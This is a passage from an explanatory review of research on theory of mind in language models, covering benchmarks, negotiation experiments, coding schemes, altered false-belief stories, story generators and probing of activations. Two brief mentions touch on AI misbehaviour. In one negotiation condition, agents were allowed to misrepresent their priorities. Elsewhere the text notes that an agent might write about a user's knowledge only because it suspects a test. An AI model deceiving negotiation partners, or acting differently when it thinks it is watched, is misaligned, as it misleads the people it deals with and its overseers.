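Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark of 1,740 real opening requests. They expected the assistant to ask a clarifying or follow-up question in response to some, and to do the task without asking in response to the others. Models from 2024 and early 2025 behaved correctly on 96.1% of the requests that needed no question and 2.2% of those that did. An assistant that never asked questions would score 100% and 0%, so the 96.1% score is not evidence that the models could tell the two kinds of request apart.

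The labels are weak ground truth, though. They come from a program that predicted from the opening request how the user would continue, and it scored only 0.61, where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. The researchers kept its most confident correct predictions, but a user's later clarification does not prove that an earlier question would have helped.

### Negotiating with a partner whose priorities are hidden

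Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, asked whether agents that negotiate fluently keep a model of their partner or just produce plausible dialogue. They wrote 40 scenarios about job offers and supplier contracts. Each had five issues with five possible outcomes, and each side had a private table of the points each outcome was worth. Two families of models played the two sides in 160 negotiations.

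One of the five issues was compatible, meaning both sides wanted the same outcome. For example, an employer and a candidate might both want an early start date. Two other issues mattered more to one side than the other, so both could gain by trading concessions. The researchers calculated the value of all 3,125 possible deals and identified the Pareto frontier, which is the set of deals where neither side can do better without the other doing worse.

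The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of negotiations. The table compares their deals with one picked at random from those both sides would accept.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Compatible issue missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The agents saved some joint value, but did no better than chance on the other two measures. Their failure on the compatible issue is odd, because an agent that ignored its partner and held out for its own preferred outcome would have got it right. The agents apparently conceded on this issue, as if they assumed their partner wanted the opposite. Human negotiators are known to make this mistake too, although Li and colleagues did not test people on these scenarios.

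Nobody asked the agents about their partner's priorities during the negotiation, so the deals come close to measuring whether agents represent those priorities unprompted. The instructions did contain a hint, because they told agents in one condition to describe their own priorities truthfully and in the other that they could misrepresent them. Allowing agents to mislead made little difference. They lost 21.6% of the joint value, compared with 19.5% when told to be truthful.

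Li and colleagues then asked a model direct questions about the fixed transcripts 2,880 times. Given one side's point table, the model identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did no better when cast as a participant than as an outside analyst.

To test for projection, the researchers gave the analyst the same transcript but varied its own point table. The analyst was right 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched those of the person it was judging, and 51.6% when they were reversed. Rewriting that person's messages in a more assertive or accommodating tone made a difference of 5.3 percentage points, and calling the person senior or junior made no difference. An analyst can reasonably treat its own preferences as weak evidence of what others want, but here the transcript should have outweighed them. A benchmark whose characters share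 the model's preferences will therefore overstate the model's ability.

In a further comparison, the model was asked what its partner believed about it. Its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. From this comparison, which is the basis for the paper's title, Li and colleagues conclude that agents track the conversation better than the mind behind it. A simpler explanation for much of the match is that the same model answered every question, so it was partly predicting its own reading of the same transcript. The deals are stronger evidence because they don't depend on these questions.

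### Do gains on stories help in live conversation?

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether four ways to raise a model's score on theory-of-mind stories also improve its conversations. Two methods prompted the model to consider the user's needs and knowledge, and two trained it further on stories. The researchers applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B and three to GPT-4o, on which they could not use one of the training methods.

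None of the methods significantly improved results on mathematics, coding, document editing and similar tasks in simulated conversations. They did better on emotional support, where the best method raised GPT-4o's score for counselling replies from 7.37 to 7.58 out of 10. In a human study, 100 people each held a three-round conversation about a problem such as academic pressure and ranked replies from the different versions of a model in every round. They showed no significant preference for any version (p = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama).

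This is a weak test for GPT-4o because it had little improvement to carry over: its score on one set of stories had risen only from 49.0% to 52.0% at best. Llama provides a stronger test. After reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers, its accuracy on another set of stories rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Yet participants ranked its replies first 11.3% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified model, and its counselling replies scored lower on ethical quality.

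People may prefer a reply for its tone or length, so these rankings do not measure theory of mind alone. In one example, a user says only that they took photos at an art gallery. The unmodified model invites questions, while the modified ones guess what the user might want to know. Such a guess could be helpful or unwelcome, and testing whether a model can distinguish these cases would require a comparison with users who need nothing.

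### Establishing what people knew

Researchers who study real conversations also have to find out what each speaker knew. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used recordings of pairs in which a searcher explored a building while a director with an incomplete map guided them by voice. Three models annotated transcripts of six conversations (1,142 utterances), recording each speaker's beliefs, goals and commitments after every utterance. Two people did the same, first from the transcripts alone and then with video from the searcher's head camera. The annotations made with video served as the reference.

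This is a cued test, since the models had to fill in a field for each belief. Each model then counted the differences between its own records and the reference, and Claude did the same for the people's records. Claude Sonnet 4's records had 3,398 differences, o3-mini's and Gemma's had 1,265 each, and those of the people working without video had 1,578. The ranking means little, because the records weren't all judged by the same model and each model judged its own. When the researchers checked one conversation by hand, only 52% of the differences Claude had found in the people's records were real. It is still plausible that people added fewer beliefs that the evidence didn't support than any of the models did.

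Anyone who studies ordinary chat logs may face the same difficulty the people had without video, because a transcript may not show what a speaker could see or had already learned. Researchers can avoid this by controlling the information themselves, for instance by deciding whether Priya receives the caretaker's message.

### Coding replies and messages

To turn free text into data, researchers write a coding scheme, a set of categories with rules for applying them. At least two people code a sample independently, and the researchers measure how often the coders agree. The researchers then check a language model's codes against the human ones and usually have the model code the rest.

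How a study categorises replies affects its result. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a yes-or-no code that counts a reply as correcting a false presupposition if the reply challenges it "explicitly or implicitly". Chen and colleagues use four categories, including one for replies that use the right fact without mentioning the error. Such a reply may contain nothing false but can leave the user believing the mistake, so a study of whether agents inform users should not count it as a success.

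A scheme for coding messages between agents needs to cover saying too much as well as too little. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) has one code for repeating what either agent has already said and another for ignoring a partner's request for information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's failure to send evidence from the recipient's failure to use evidence it received.

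Raw agreement can mislead when one category is rare, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, two AI judges disagreed on only 2.0% of replies about whether the model had fully accepted the false premise, but kappa was just 0.58 because full acceptance was rare. If each judge found it in 2.5% of replies, they would agree about 95.1% of the time by chance, so even 98.0% agreement would be only a small improvement. In another experiment, where acceptance was more common, the judges disagreed more often (3.5%) but kappa was 0.92. Readers therefore need to know each category's base rate, or how common it is, as well as kappa. Agreement reached after discussion, such as the 100% that Kowalyshyn and Scheutz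 report, doesn't show how reliable the codes were beforehand.

### What a reasoning trace can add

A trace may show whether a model considered someone's knowledge before acting. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports that more than 95% of the traces from two Qwen models contained the word "wait", compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the Qwen models were also less likely to leave a false statement unchallenged. Starting replies with "Wait a minute" made models object to more false statements, but in some cases also to more true ones. The word may therefore signal general suspicion rather than attention to what the user believes.

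Traces can also mislead about a particular decision. An agent might write that Priya may not have heard about the gate and then leave the gate out of the email. Some models did something similar in the word-choosing game EAST, where they described their partner's knowledge correctly but ignored it. A coder who read only the trace would overrate such an agent, and could also underrate one that told Priya about the gate without mentioning in its trace what she knows. An agent might also mention her knowledge only because it suspects a test. Researchers should therefore code traces and actions separately, ideally with different coders, and compare both between the informed and uninformed conditions.

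### A worked coding scheme

Suppose researchers have two agents each email Priya her invoice 400 times. In 200 of each agent's runs, she has not heard about the side gate (the uninformed condition), and in the other 200 she has (the informed condition). Coders see only the emails and don't know which condition each came from.

| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Told as news | "Please note that the van now has to use the side gate." |
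| Mentioned as known | "As you know, the van should use the side gate." |
| Hinted | "Please check the delivery details before Saturday." |
| Not mentioned | The email covers only the invoice |

The second code is needed because "as you know" is appropriate when Priya has heard and a mistake when she hasn't. A scheme that recorded only whether the email mentioned the gate would treat the two cases alike. The main measure is

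D = rate of "told as news" when uninformed − rate of "told as news" when informed.

The results below are invented for illustration.

| | Uninformed | Informed | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| Agent B | 45% | 5% | 40 points |

With 200 emails per condition, each value of D has a margin of error of about 8 points, so Agent A's true value could easily be zero. Agent A warns Priya more often than Agent B does when she needs it, and she might well prefer Agent A, but it seems to tell everyone about the gate. Agent B's emails depend strongly on whether she has heard, though it fails to warn her in more than half of the cases where she hasn't.

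On average, coding errors make a real difference between conditions look smaller but do not create one, unless the coders can guess the condition and code more generously when they think Priya has not heard. If, in both conditions, coders recognise a proportion s of the emails that tell Priya the news and wrongly apply the code to a proportion f of the others, a true rate p appears as f + (s − f)p. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels the standalone f, so the observed D is (s − f) times the true D. With s at 90% and f at 5%, a true difference of 40 points appears as 34.

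## Changing the setting and checking for consistency

In the invented results above, Agent B told Priya about the side gate mostly when she had not heard about it. But all 400 of its emails concerned one hall, one gate and one customer, so the agent might have been following a narrow rule about delivery instructions in booking files. Researchers can test that possibility by changing the setting, whereas another 400 emails like these would only reduce the margin of error.

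| What changes | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Surface details | Priya becomes Marek, and the hall becomes a library | Give the warning |
| One fact that matters | Priya helped the caretaker write the new delivery instructions | Leave the warning out |
| The whole domain | A laboratory now keeps its samples in a different fridge, a technician has not heard, and the agent is printing her labels | Give the warning |

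An agent that warns everyone about everything would get the first and last rows right, so a test also needs changes that should alter the agent's behaviour. Adding more settings cannot solve the logical problem. But a rule that covers both gates and fridges must be more general than one about delivery instructions, and the agent is less likely to have picked it up by accident.

Surface changes alone made early language models less reliable. *ToMChallenges* (Ma, Gao and Xu, 2023) tested three OpenAI models, including GPT-4, on Sally–Anne stories and stories about misleading containers, and found that their answers were inconsistent across prompts and types of question.

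### Stories with one fact changed

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took two stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly in Kosinski's study and changed the facts that made them false-belief stories. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Ullman had GPT-3.5 complete a sentence about what someone believed and recorded the probability of each answer.

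| Story | Change | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | The first container | 94% |
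| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them | The first container | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | The first container | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The first container | 99% |

The last row is the most striking because Mark put the cat in the box himself. GPT-3.5 seems to have learned to answer this kind of story with the object's previous location, whichever character the question is about.

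Some of the stories are less clear than the table suggests. If Sam cannot read, she has no way to know what is in the bag, so "popcorn" would not be right either. The story with the phone call still includes a sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which could mislead a careful reader. The story with the transparent bag has neither of these problems.

GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to details that should not matter. When the story with the transparent bag ended with Sam delighted by her find, the model correctly completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn". An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate", and Ullman traced the difference to an accidental double space in the story.

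Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. By analogy, a machine that gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right but cannot do 213 × 261 has probably memorised the easy answers. This comparison is fair when failures follow a pattern, as they do here. An isolated error is weaker evidence, since a person who understands multiplication may also get 213 × 261 wrong.

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) turned Ullman's changes into a larger set of 183 questions. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.) GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the standard questions about moved objects correctly. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on them instead of in them.

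Kosinski argues that either language models that pass these tests have a theory of mind, or the tests do not measure it. Ullman rejects both options because a test can be valid for children but not for language models. A conclusion about what someone is thinking also depends on what else is known about how they work. Children have seen far less text than language models, so they are much less likely to have learned the answers from similar stories.

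### What later models do

Anyone who reuses Ullman's stories today has to assume that they are in the models' training data. *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks* (De Haan, 2025) therefore tested models from 2025 on new stories based on the same changes. A model earned full marks only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. The table shows the percentage of available marks earned, with the four changes to the label story averaged.

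| Model | Label stories | Transparent containers, moved object | "On" instead of "in" | Told about the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 69 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Grok-3-mini | 88 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 81 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Most of the failures that Ullman found no longer occurred, but the two seen in GPT-4 remained. Each change was tested with only one new story, so every score of zero is based on very little material. When five models all fail the same story, the story may be unclear, and testing it on a group of people would show whether it is. All of these models now have successors, so the zeros may not apply to current systems.

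Claude without reasoning made an error that was easy to correct. In one scenario, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes the label himself and later reads the words "nike shoes". The model answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When de Haan asked "Why?", which added no information about Jake, the model reconsidered and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys in.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, conclude that training models to reason has mainly made them more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of reasoning about minds. The shoe box case supports this conclusion, but the comparison covers only Claude, the one model that could be tested with reasoning on and off.

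### Ignorance of minds or of glass

A model may fail these stories because it knows too little about the physical world. De Haan suggests that the two remaining changes are trivial only for someone who can picture the room. A person imagines John walking in and seeing the cat on top of the box, while a model has to work out from the word "on" that the cat is in plain view.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested explanations of this kind by spelling out one missing step at a time. In one of their 14 stories, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model must identify which of the two foods she loves eating. They ran each version of each story 20 times.

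| What the story says | GPT-4 correct (%) |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20.4 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20.4 |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40.4 |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27.1 |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 55.7 |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 89.6 |

Keller and Eisenmann cite these results as evidence that many of the errors come from a model's limited knowledge of the world, not from an inability to represent beliefs. They point out that a language model has never seen a transparent bag. The table only partly supports this explanation. Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so GPT-4's problem was not a lack of knowledge about transparent materials. The large improvement came when the story said that Anna recognised the contents. But inferring that a person will recognise what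 they look at is part of theory of mind, and the added sentence also nearly gives away the answer.

The study does show that GPT-4 was not just matching the story to a familiar plot. If it had been, it would have kept answering "jam" even after the added sentence. Pi and colleagues attribute the failures to not inferring that someone who looks at a thing will recognise it, which is a more precise explanation than a lack of theory of mind.

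In the example of the cat on the box, a researcher could separate the two explanations by also asking the model what is visible from the doorway. If the model answers that the cat is visible but that John expects the cat to be on the basket, it has the physical knowledge but is not applying it to John.

### The same problem with fruit and films

Changing one fact in a familiar story leaves most of it intact. Muchovej and colleagues went further and built two settings with different subjects that were intended to share the same logic. They used these settings to test for coherence, abstractness and consistency, the three properties they require of a theory of mind.

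In ContainerWorld, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each may hold apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside but has a belief about what each one holds. He likes apples, oranges or both. The model predicts which container he will open. In MovieWorld, a visitor to a foreign film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The films may be action, romance or a mixture, and waiting replaces walking.

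ContainerWorld has 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 situations, from 9 combinations of beliefs about the two containers, 3 of likes and dislikes, and 9 of actual contents. Each situation has a counterpart in MovieWorld.

To test coherence, the researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of several simple programs. One combined beliefs, desires and costs as people are thought to, and the others left out part of this. GPT-4o's predictions matched the full program's best in both settings, although less closely in MovieWorld.

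ContainerWorld is a fairly easy test of coherence. Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he likes. This happens in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so a program that always predicts "box" is right about 85% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions matched the full program's more closely than this one's, so it must have correctly predicted that Jason would cross the room in some cases.

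Abstractness requires a model to treat the two settings alike, since only the subject has changed. The researchers measured the correlation between GPT-4o's answers in the two settings, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. They also reversed the problem by telling the model what the person did and asking what the person believed or wanted.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between settings | 95% confidence interval |
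|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

A correlation of 0.48 means that GPT-4o's probabilities in one setting account for about 23% (0.48²) of the variation in its probabilities in the other. For desires, they account for about 3%.

The result for beliefs has a simpler explanation than an abstract model, even though it looks like the best evidence for one. When GPT-4o had to infer what Jason believed, the prompt told it what the containers really held. If GPT-4o assumed his beliefs were true, it would give matching answers about fruit and films without considering his behaviour.

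The two settings are also not quite equivalent. If the box holds apples and oranges, someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple, but someone who dislikes romance cannot watch only the action half of a mixed film and might sensibly wait for a pure action film. A model could therefore make different predictions in the two settings and be correct in both. This difference clearly affects only 2 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, but Jason should go to the basket in only 4 of the 27. It could explain part of the low correlation for actions, though probably not all of it.

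### Working backwards from an action

To be consistent, a model's explanations must match its predictions within the same setting, as in the earlier example of Dana at her desk. Explaining an action involves reasoning from it back to a mental state, which cognitive scientists call inverse planning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes this as an observer reversing the process it uses to choose its own actions from beliefs and desires.

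Suppose Jason believes the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges. The observer initially considers Jason's three possible tastes equally likely and assigns his possible actions the probabilities in the second column.

| What Jason likes | Predicted chance that he goes to the basket | Probability of this taste if he goes to the basket | Probability of this taste if he opens the box |
|---|---|---|---|
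| Both fruits | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Only apples | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Only oranges | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. If Jason goes to the basket, the probability that he likes only oranges is

(0.90 × ⅓) / (0.05 × ⅓ + 0.05 × ⅓ + 0.90 × ⅓) = 0.90.

The result depends on the starting probabilities, so an observer who already knew that hardly anyone dislikes apples could reach a lower figure and still be consistent.

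An observer can be consistent without being accurate. Someone who thought that people walk towards fruit they dislike would make bad predictions, but could still draw exactly the conclusions that those predictions imply. This is why Muchovej and colleagues can say that they do not require a model's theory to be human.

They correlated the answers implied by GPT-4o's action predictions with those it gave when asked directly, and the correlations were far from perfect in both settings. They also tried a more forgiving check that does not assume a model reasons by Bayes' rule. They put the belief or desire that GPT-4o inferred from an action back into the original question and checked whether the model then predicted that action. GPT-4o was not fully consistent on this check either.

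The forgiving check has an uneven baseline because most combinations of belief and desire lead to the box. A randomly chosen combination would explain a visit to the box about 85% of the time and a visit to the basket about 15%, so errors about the basket are more informative. The paper also calls GPT-4o's predictions and inferences "unrelated", but its evidence shows only that they fall short of near-perfect agreement.

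The study tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, using a version from May of that year. Muchovej and colleagues presented the work at a conference in 2025, before the full paper appeared in 2026, and no repeat with a newer model seems to have been published. They expect other language models to do similarly, but de Haan's results are a reason for caution, because models from 2025 handled most of the changes that GPT-3.5 had failed on. GPT-4o also does not write a reasoning trace before it answers, and in Ackerman's game a trace made a large difference. The paper's title is accurate about GPT-4o, but the study does not establish whether it is accurate about language models in late 2026.

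### Would people pass?

Muchovej and colleagues' "human" standard is a program based on earlier research into how people judge others' actions. They did not test any people. The program gives exactly the same answer to equivalent questions every time, but a person asked for hundreds of probabilities about Jason would get tired, round their answers and sometimes contradict themselves. Their correlation between the two settings would therefore be below 1 even if they used a single theory throughout.

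There is no human baseline for how well a person's answers about fruit match the same person's answers about films. GPT-4o's 0.48 would be a serious failure if people scored 0.9, but a modest one if they scored 0.6. It would also help to know how consistently people and GPT-4o each answer when the fruit questions are reworded, because answers in two different settings cannot be expected to agree better than answers to two versions of the same setting.

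Existing evidence suggests that people would do better than GPT-4o but not perfectly. Their success in NCP-ExploreToM hardly varied between settings, but they do somewhat worse when the popcorn bag is transparent. Working backwards from evidence to causes would probably be harder for them than prediction, because people often neglect starting probabilities when they do this.

If people failed this standard too, meeting it would still be useful, because an assistant that predicts and explains Dana's behaviour from the same assumptions is easier to rely on. But failing it would not show that a system lacks theory of mind, unless we also concluded that people lack it.

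### Memorised tests and generated ones

An altered setting loses its value as a test once it is published, because later models may train on it. For this reason, Ullman declined to provide a program for producing altered stories. Given enough examples, a model could learn to pass any test the program produced, and nobody would know whether it had learned to reason about minds.

Memorisation can mean that a model has seen a particular story with its answer, or that it has seen so many similar stories that it can predict the kind of answer. Using new stories prevents only the first. De Haan found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a story was a classic false-belief test, although high scores on other kinds of task suggest that they did more than recognise the format. Researchers can estimate the effect of having seen particular stories by comparing a model's scores on published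 and new stories that people find equally difficult. Searching the training data for the stories is harder, because companies rarely reveal that data, and a check by Shapira and colleagues was inconclusive.

In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a story generator called ExploreToM. A language model suggests a plausible setting, with characters, rooms and objects. An ordinary program then assembles a plot from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. After each action, it updates the state of the world and what every character believes. Characters may also watch in secret, or miss an event while looking at a phone. The program can write questions and work out the answers from its records, without relying on a language model's judgement. In a check of 100 questions, human answers agreed with the program's 99% of the time.

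The generator also looks for plots that a particular model finds difficult. It extends unfinished plots a few actions at a time and gives priority to those with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the proportion of questions about plot s that the model answers correctly. The term h(s) is smaller when more of the plot's possible continuations would meet the researchers' requirements, such as having three characters and two rooms. The search therefore favours plots that the model already misunderstands and that can still become the kind of story the researchers want.

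The paper's abstract gives accuracies as low as 0% for Llama-3.1-70B and 9% for GPT-4o. These are the worst results among many sets of stories, all chosen because the model did badly on them. In a random sample of questions from the stories built to be difficult for each model, Llama answered 57% correctly and GPT-4o 61%.

Many of the errors were on questions that don't require reasoning about beliefs. Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if the right answer depends on which character it asks about. GPT-4o answered 58% of these correctly, but only 37% of the questions where every character would give the same answer. Questions of the second kind only require keeping track of events, so a low score on ExploreToM doesn't by itself show a failure to track beliefs. Generating stories at random would not solve this, because at least 78% of the stories the researchers generated that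 way contained no interesting question.

What happened when they trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 79,700 generated examples bears out Ullman's worry.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi (Sally–Anne stories) | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM (deeply nested beliefs) | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM (stories in more natural language) | 75% | 81% |
| FANToM (conversations that characters join and leave) | 0.3% | 0.2% |

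The model improved most on ToMi and Hi-ToM, whose stories use actions that ExploreToM also generates, and not at all on FANToM's long conversations. Sclar and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on FANToM to length, since its conversations can be over three times as long as the longest training examples. They may be right, but the results would follow the same pattern if the model had learned only to handle the kind of story ExploreToM generates.

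A generator therefore protects a test against models that have memorized particular stories, but not against models that have learned the patterns its stories follow. It may also introduce shortcuts, like the two simple rules that answer most of ExploreToM's questions about rooms and containers. Researchers can detect both problems more easily if they use one generator for training and another for the final test, with different actions and a different subject.

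Adding more stories also doesn't remove cues, because each story still ends with a question. The program's record of who knows what would be just as useful in a test that doesn't ask a question. The program could generate hundreds of office scenarios in which a colleague has or has not heard about a change, and give the agent an unrelated task in each. Its record of what the colleague believes could then be used to score whether the agent speaks up.

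## Looking for beliefs inside the model

ExploreToM's program can list what every character believes because its programmers gave it a record for each character. A language model might keep similar records, or it might reach the same answers with a behaviour rule. To find out which, researchers can look for such records inside the model, as the internal-variable standard requires.

### Reading a belief with a linear probe

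A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, without changing the model itself. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used linear probes on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and doesn't see it in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about the pitcher.

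| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They gave the model each story and statement without a question, and recorded the activations of every attention head at the last word. (An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones, and Mistral-7B has about a thousand.) For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it. A probe calculates

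probability = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the list of activations, w and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers then measured each probe's accuracy on examples they had kept out of its training.

Many heads revealed whether the statement was true. Most were no better than chance at revealing whether Noor believed it, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

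These heads might only register whether Noor saw the swap. The design partly rules this out, because neither her seeing the swap nor the truth of the statement predicts her belief by itself. A linear probe that found only these two facts, stored separately, could be right in at most three of the table's four rows, or 75% of the time. Accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that the heads already combine them. But the margin is small, and picking the best heads out of a thousand tends to inflate their scores.

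Some of a probe's accuracy may also come from its own training. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, used control tasks to check for such confounds and concluded that the belief representations have real structure. These representations were clearer in larger and fine-tuned models, but changes in wording that kept the same meaning could damage them. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found attention heads that encode a character's belief in LLaVA-Next-Video, which takes video as input.

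### Pushing the activations

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but the model may never use it. Zhu and colleagues therefore took directions from the probes' weights and shifted the activations of the most informative attention heads along them while the model answered questions about what characters believed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The last column counts a story as correct only if the model got both versions right.

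| Model and direction of the push | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no push | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, "the character believes this, and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, no push | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek, "the character believes this, and it is false" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

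The random pushes had little effect, so disturbing these heads is not enough to change the answers. Pushing Mistral along the direction that decodes the character's belief also had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality masked the belief signal. A direction can therefore predict a belief well without visibly influencing the answer.

The last direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs but lowered its accuracy on true ones. In DeepSeek the gains and losses cancelled out, and the share of stories with both versions correct was slightly below the random control. The think vector similarly raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Mistral's rise from 31% to 58% is more impressive, but a model that was somewhat sensitive to what Noor saw, and strongly biased towards the true contents, would improve in this way if adding the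 direction just offset that bias. The experiment shows that the direction affects answers about beliefs, but not whether it represents Noor's belief in particular.

The direction also affected answers to questions other than those it came from. When the researchers applied it while asking what a character would do, Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 48% to 57%. This is some evidence that the models use the same variable for more than one kind of judgement, although both kinds were answers to questions.

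### How a model looks up what someone knows

Pushing activations along a direction can only make an answer more or less likely. Researchers learn more by copying activations from one story into another, because they can choose stories for which each hypothesis predicts a different answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, mainly with Llama-3-70B, using 80 cases for each experiment. They also studied Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

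In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues propose that, as the model reads, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the marks that belong together at the word for the drink. In their account, it then answers the question in two steps. It first uses the marks for Carla and the cup to find the mark "second drink", and later uses that mark to fetch the word "coffee". They call each step a lookback, because the model looks back to an earlier word for information it stored there.

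To test this, they wrote a second story with the order reversed and new drinks, so that Carla fills her cup first, with tea. They copied the activations at the last word of the second prompt into the same place in the first. If those activations hold the answer itself, the model should answer "tea". If they hold only the mark "first drink", it should answer "beer", which comes first in the original story but is the wrong answer to both questions. When they copied activations from any layer between 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When they copied them from layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

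This result also helps address the objection that an intervention may change the answer through an unintended mechanism. A general disturbance might well turn "coffee" into something else, but it's hard to see why it would reliably produce the one drink the hypothesis predicts.

Some stories also state whether one character can see what the other does. When the researchers copied the activations for that sentence from a story where the character can see to a story where the character can't, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. This worked for layers 10 to 23. At later layers, they had to copy the activations for the question as well, which fits their proposal that the model uses another lookback to connect the question with the sentence about visibility.

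The model here seems to store who handled what and who could see whom, and to work out the belief when asked. Prakash and colleagues point out that this makes sense for a program that reads a story without knowing what anyone will ask about it. But it makes it harder to learn about spontaneous reasoning from such experiments, because the question may prompt the model to attribute a belief to Carla rather than reveal one it had already attributed to her. Likewise, an agent preparing Priya's invoice could have all the information it needs to conclude that she expects the van at the north door, and never draw that conclusion.

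The stories are also simpler than a false-belief task. Each character either knows what a container holds or doesn't, and the model is prompted to answer "unknown" in the second case. But the researchers also found the mechanism in BigToM, whose stories include false beliefs. All 80 cases in each experiment came from stories the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how the model succeeds but don't measure how often it does.

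### Where belief and reality separate

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where a model separates beliefs from facts. In a typical prompt, Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, and the last sentence, about what Anna thinks or what is true, is left unfinished. They searched for small parts of the activations that changed the answer when copied between prompts, and found two in 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2. The "value slot" holds a colour. The "router" acts at the end of the prompt and selects whether the model gives the colour Anna believes it is or the real one.

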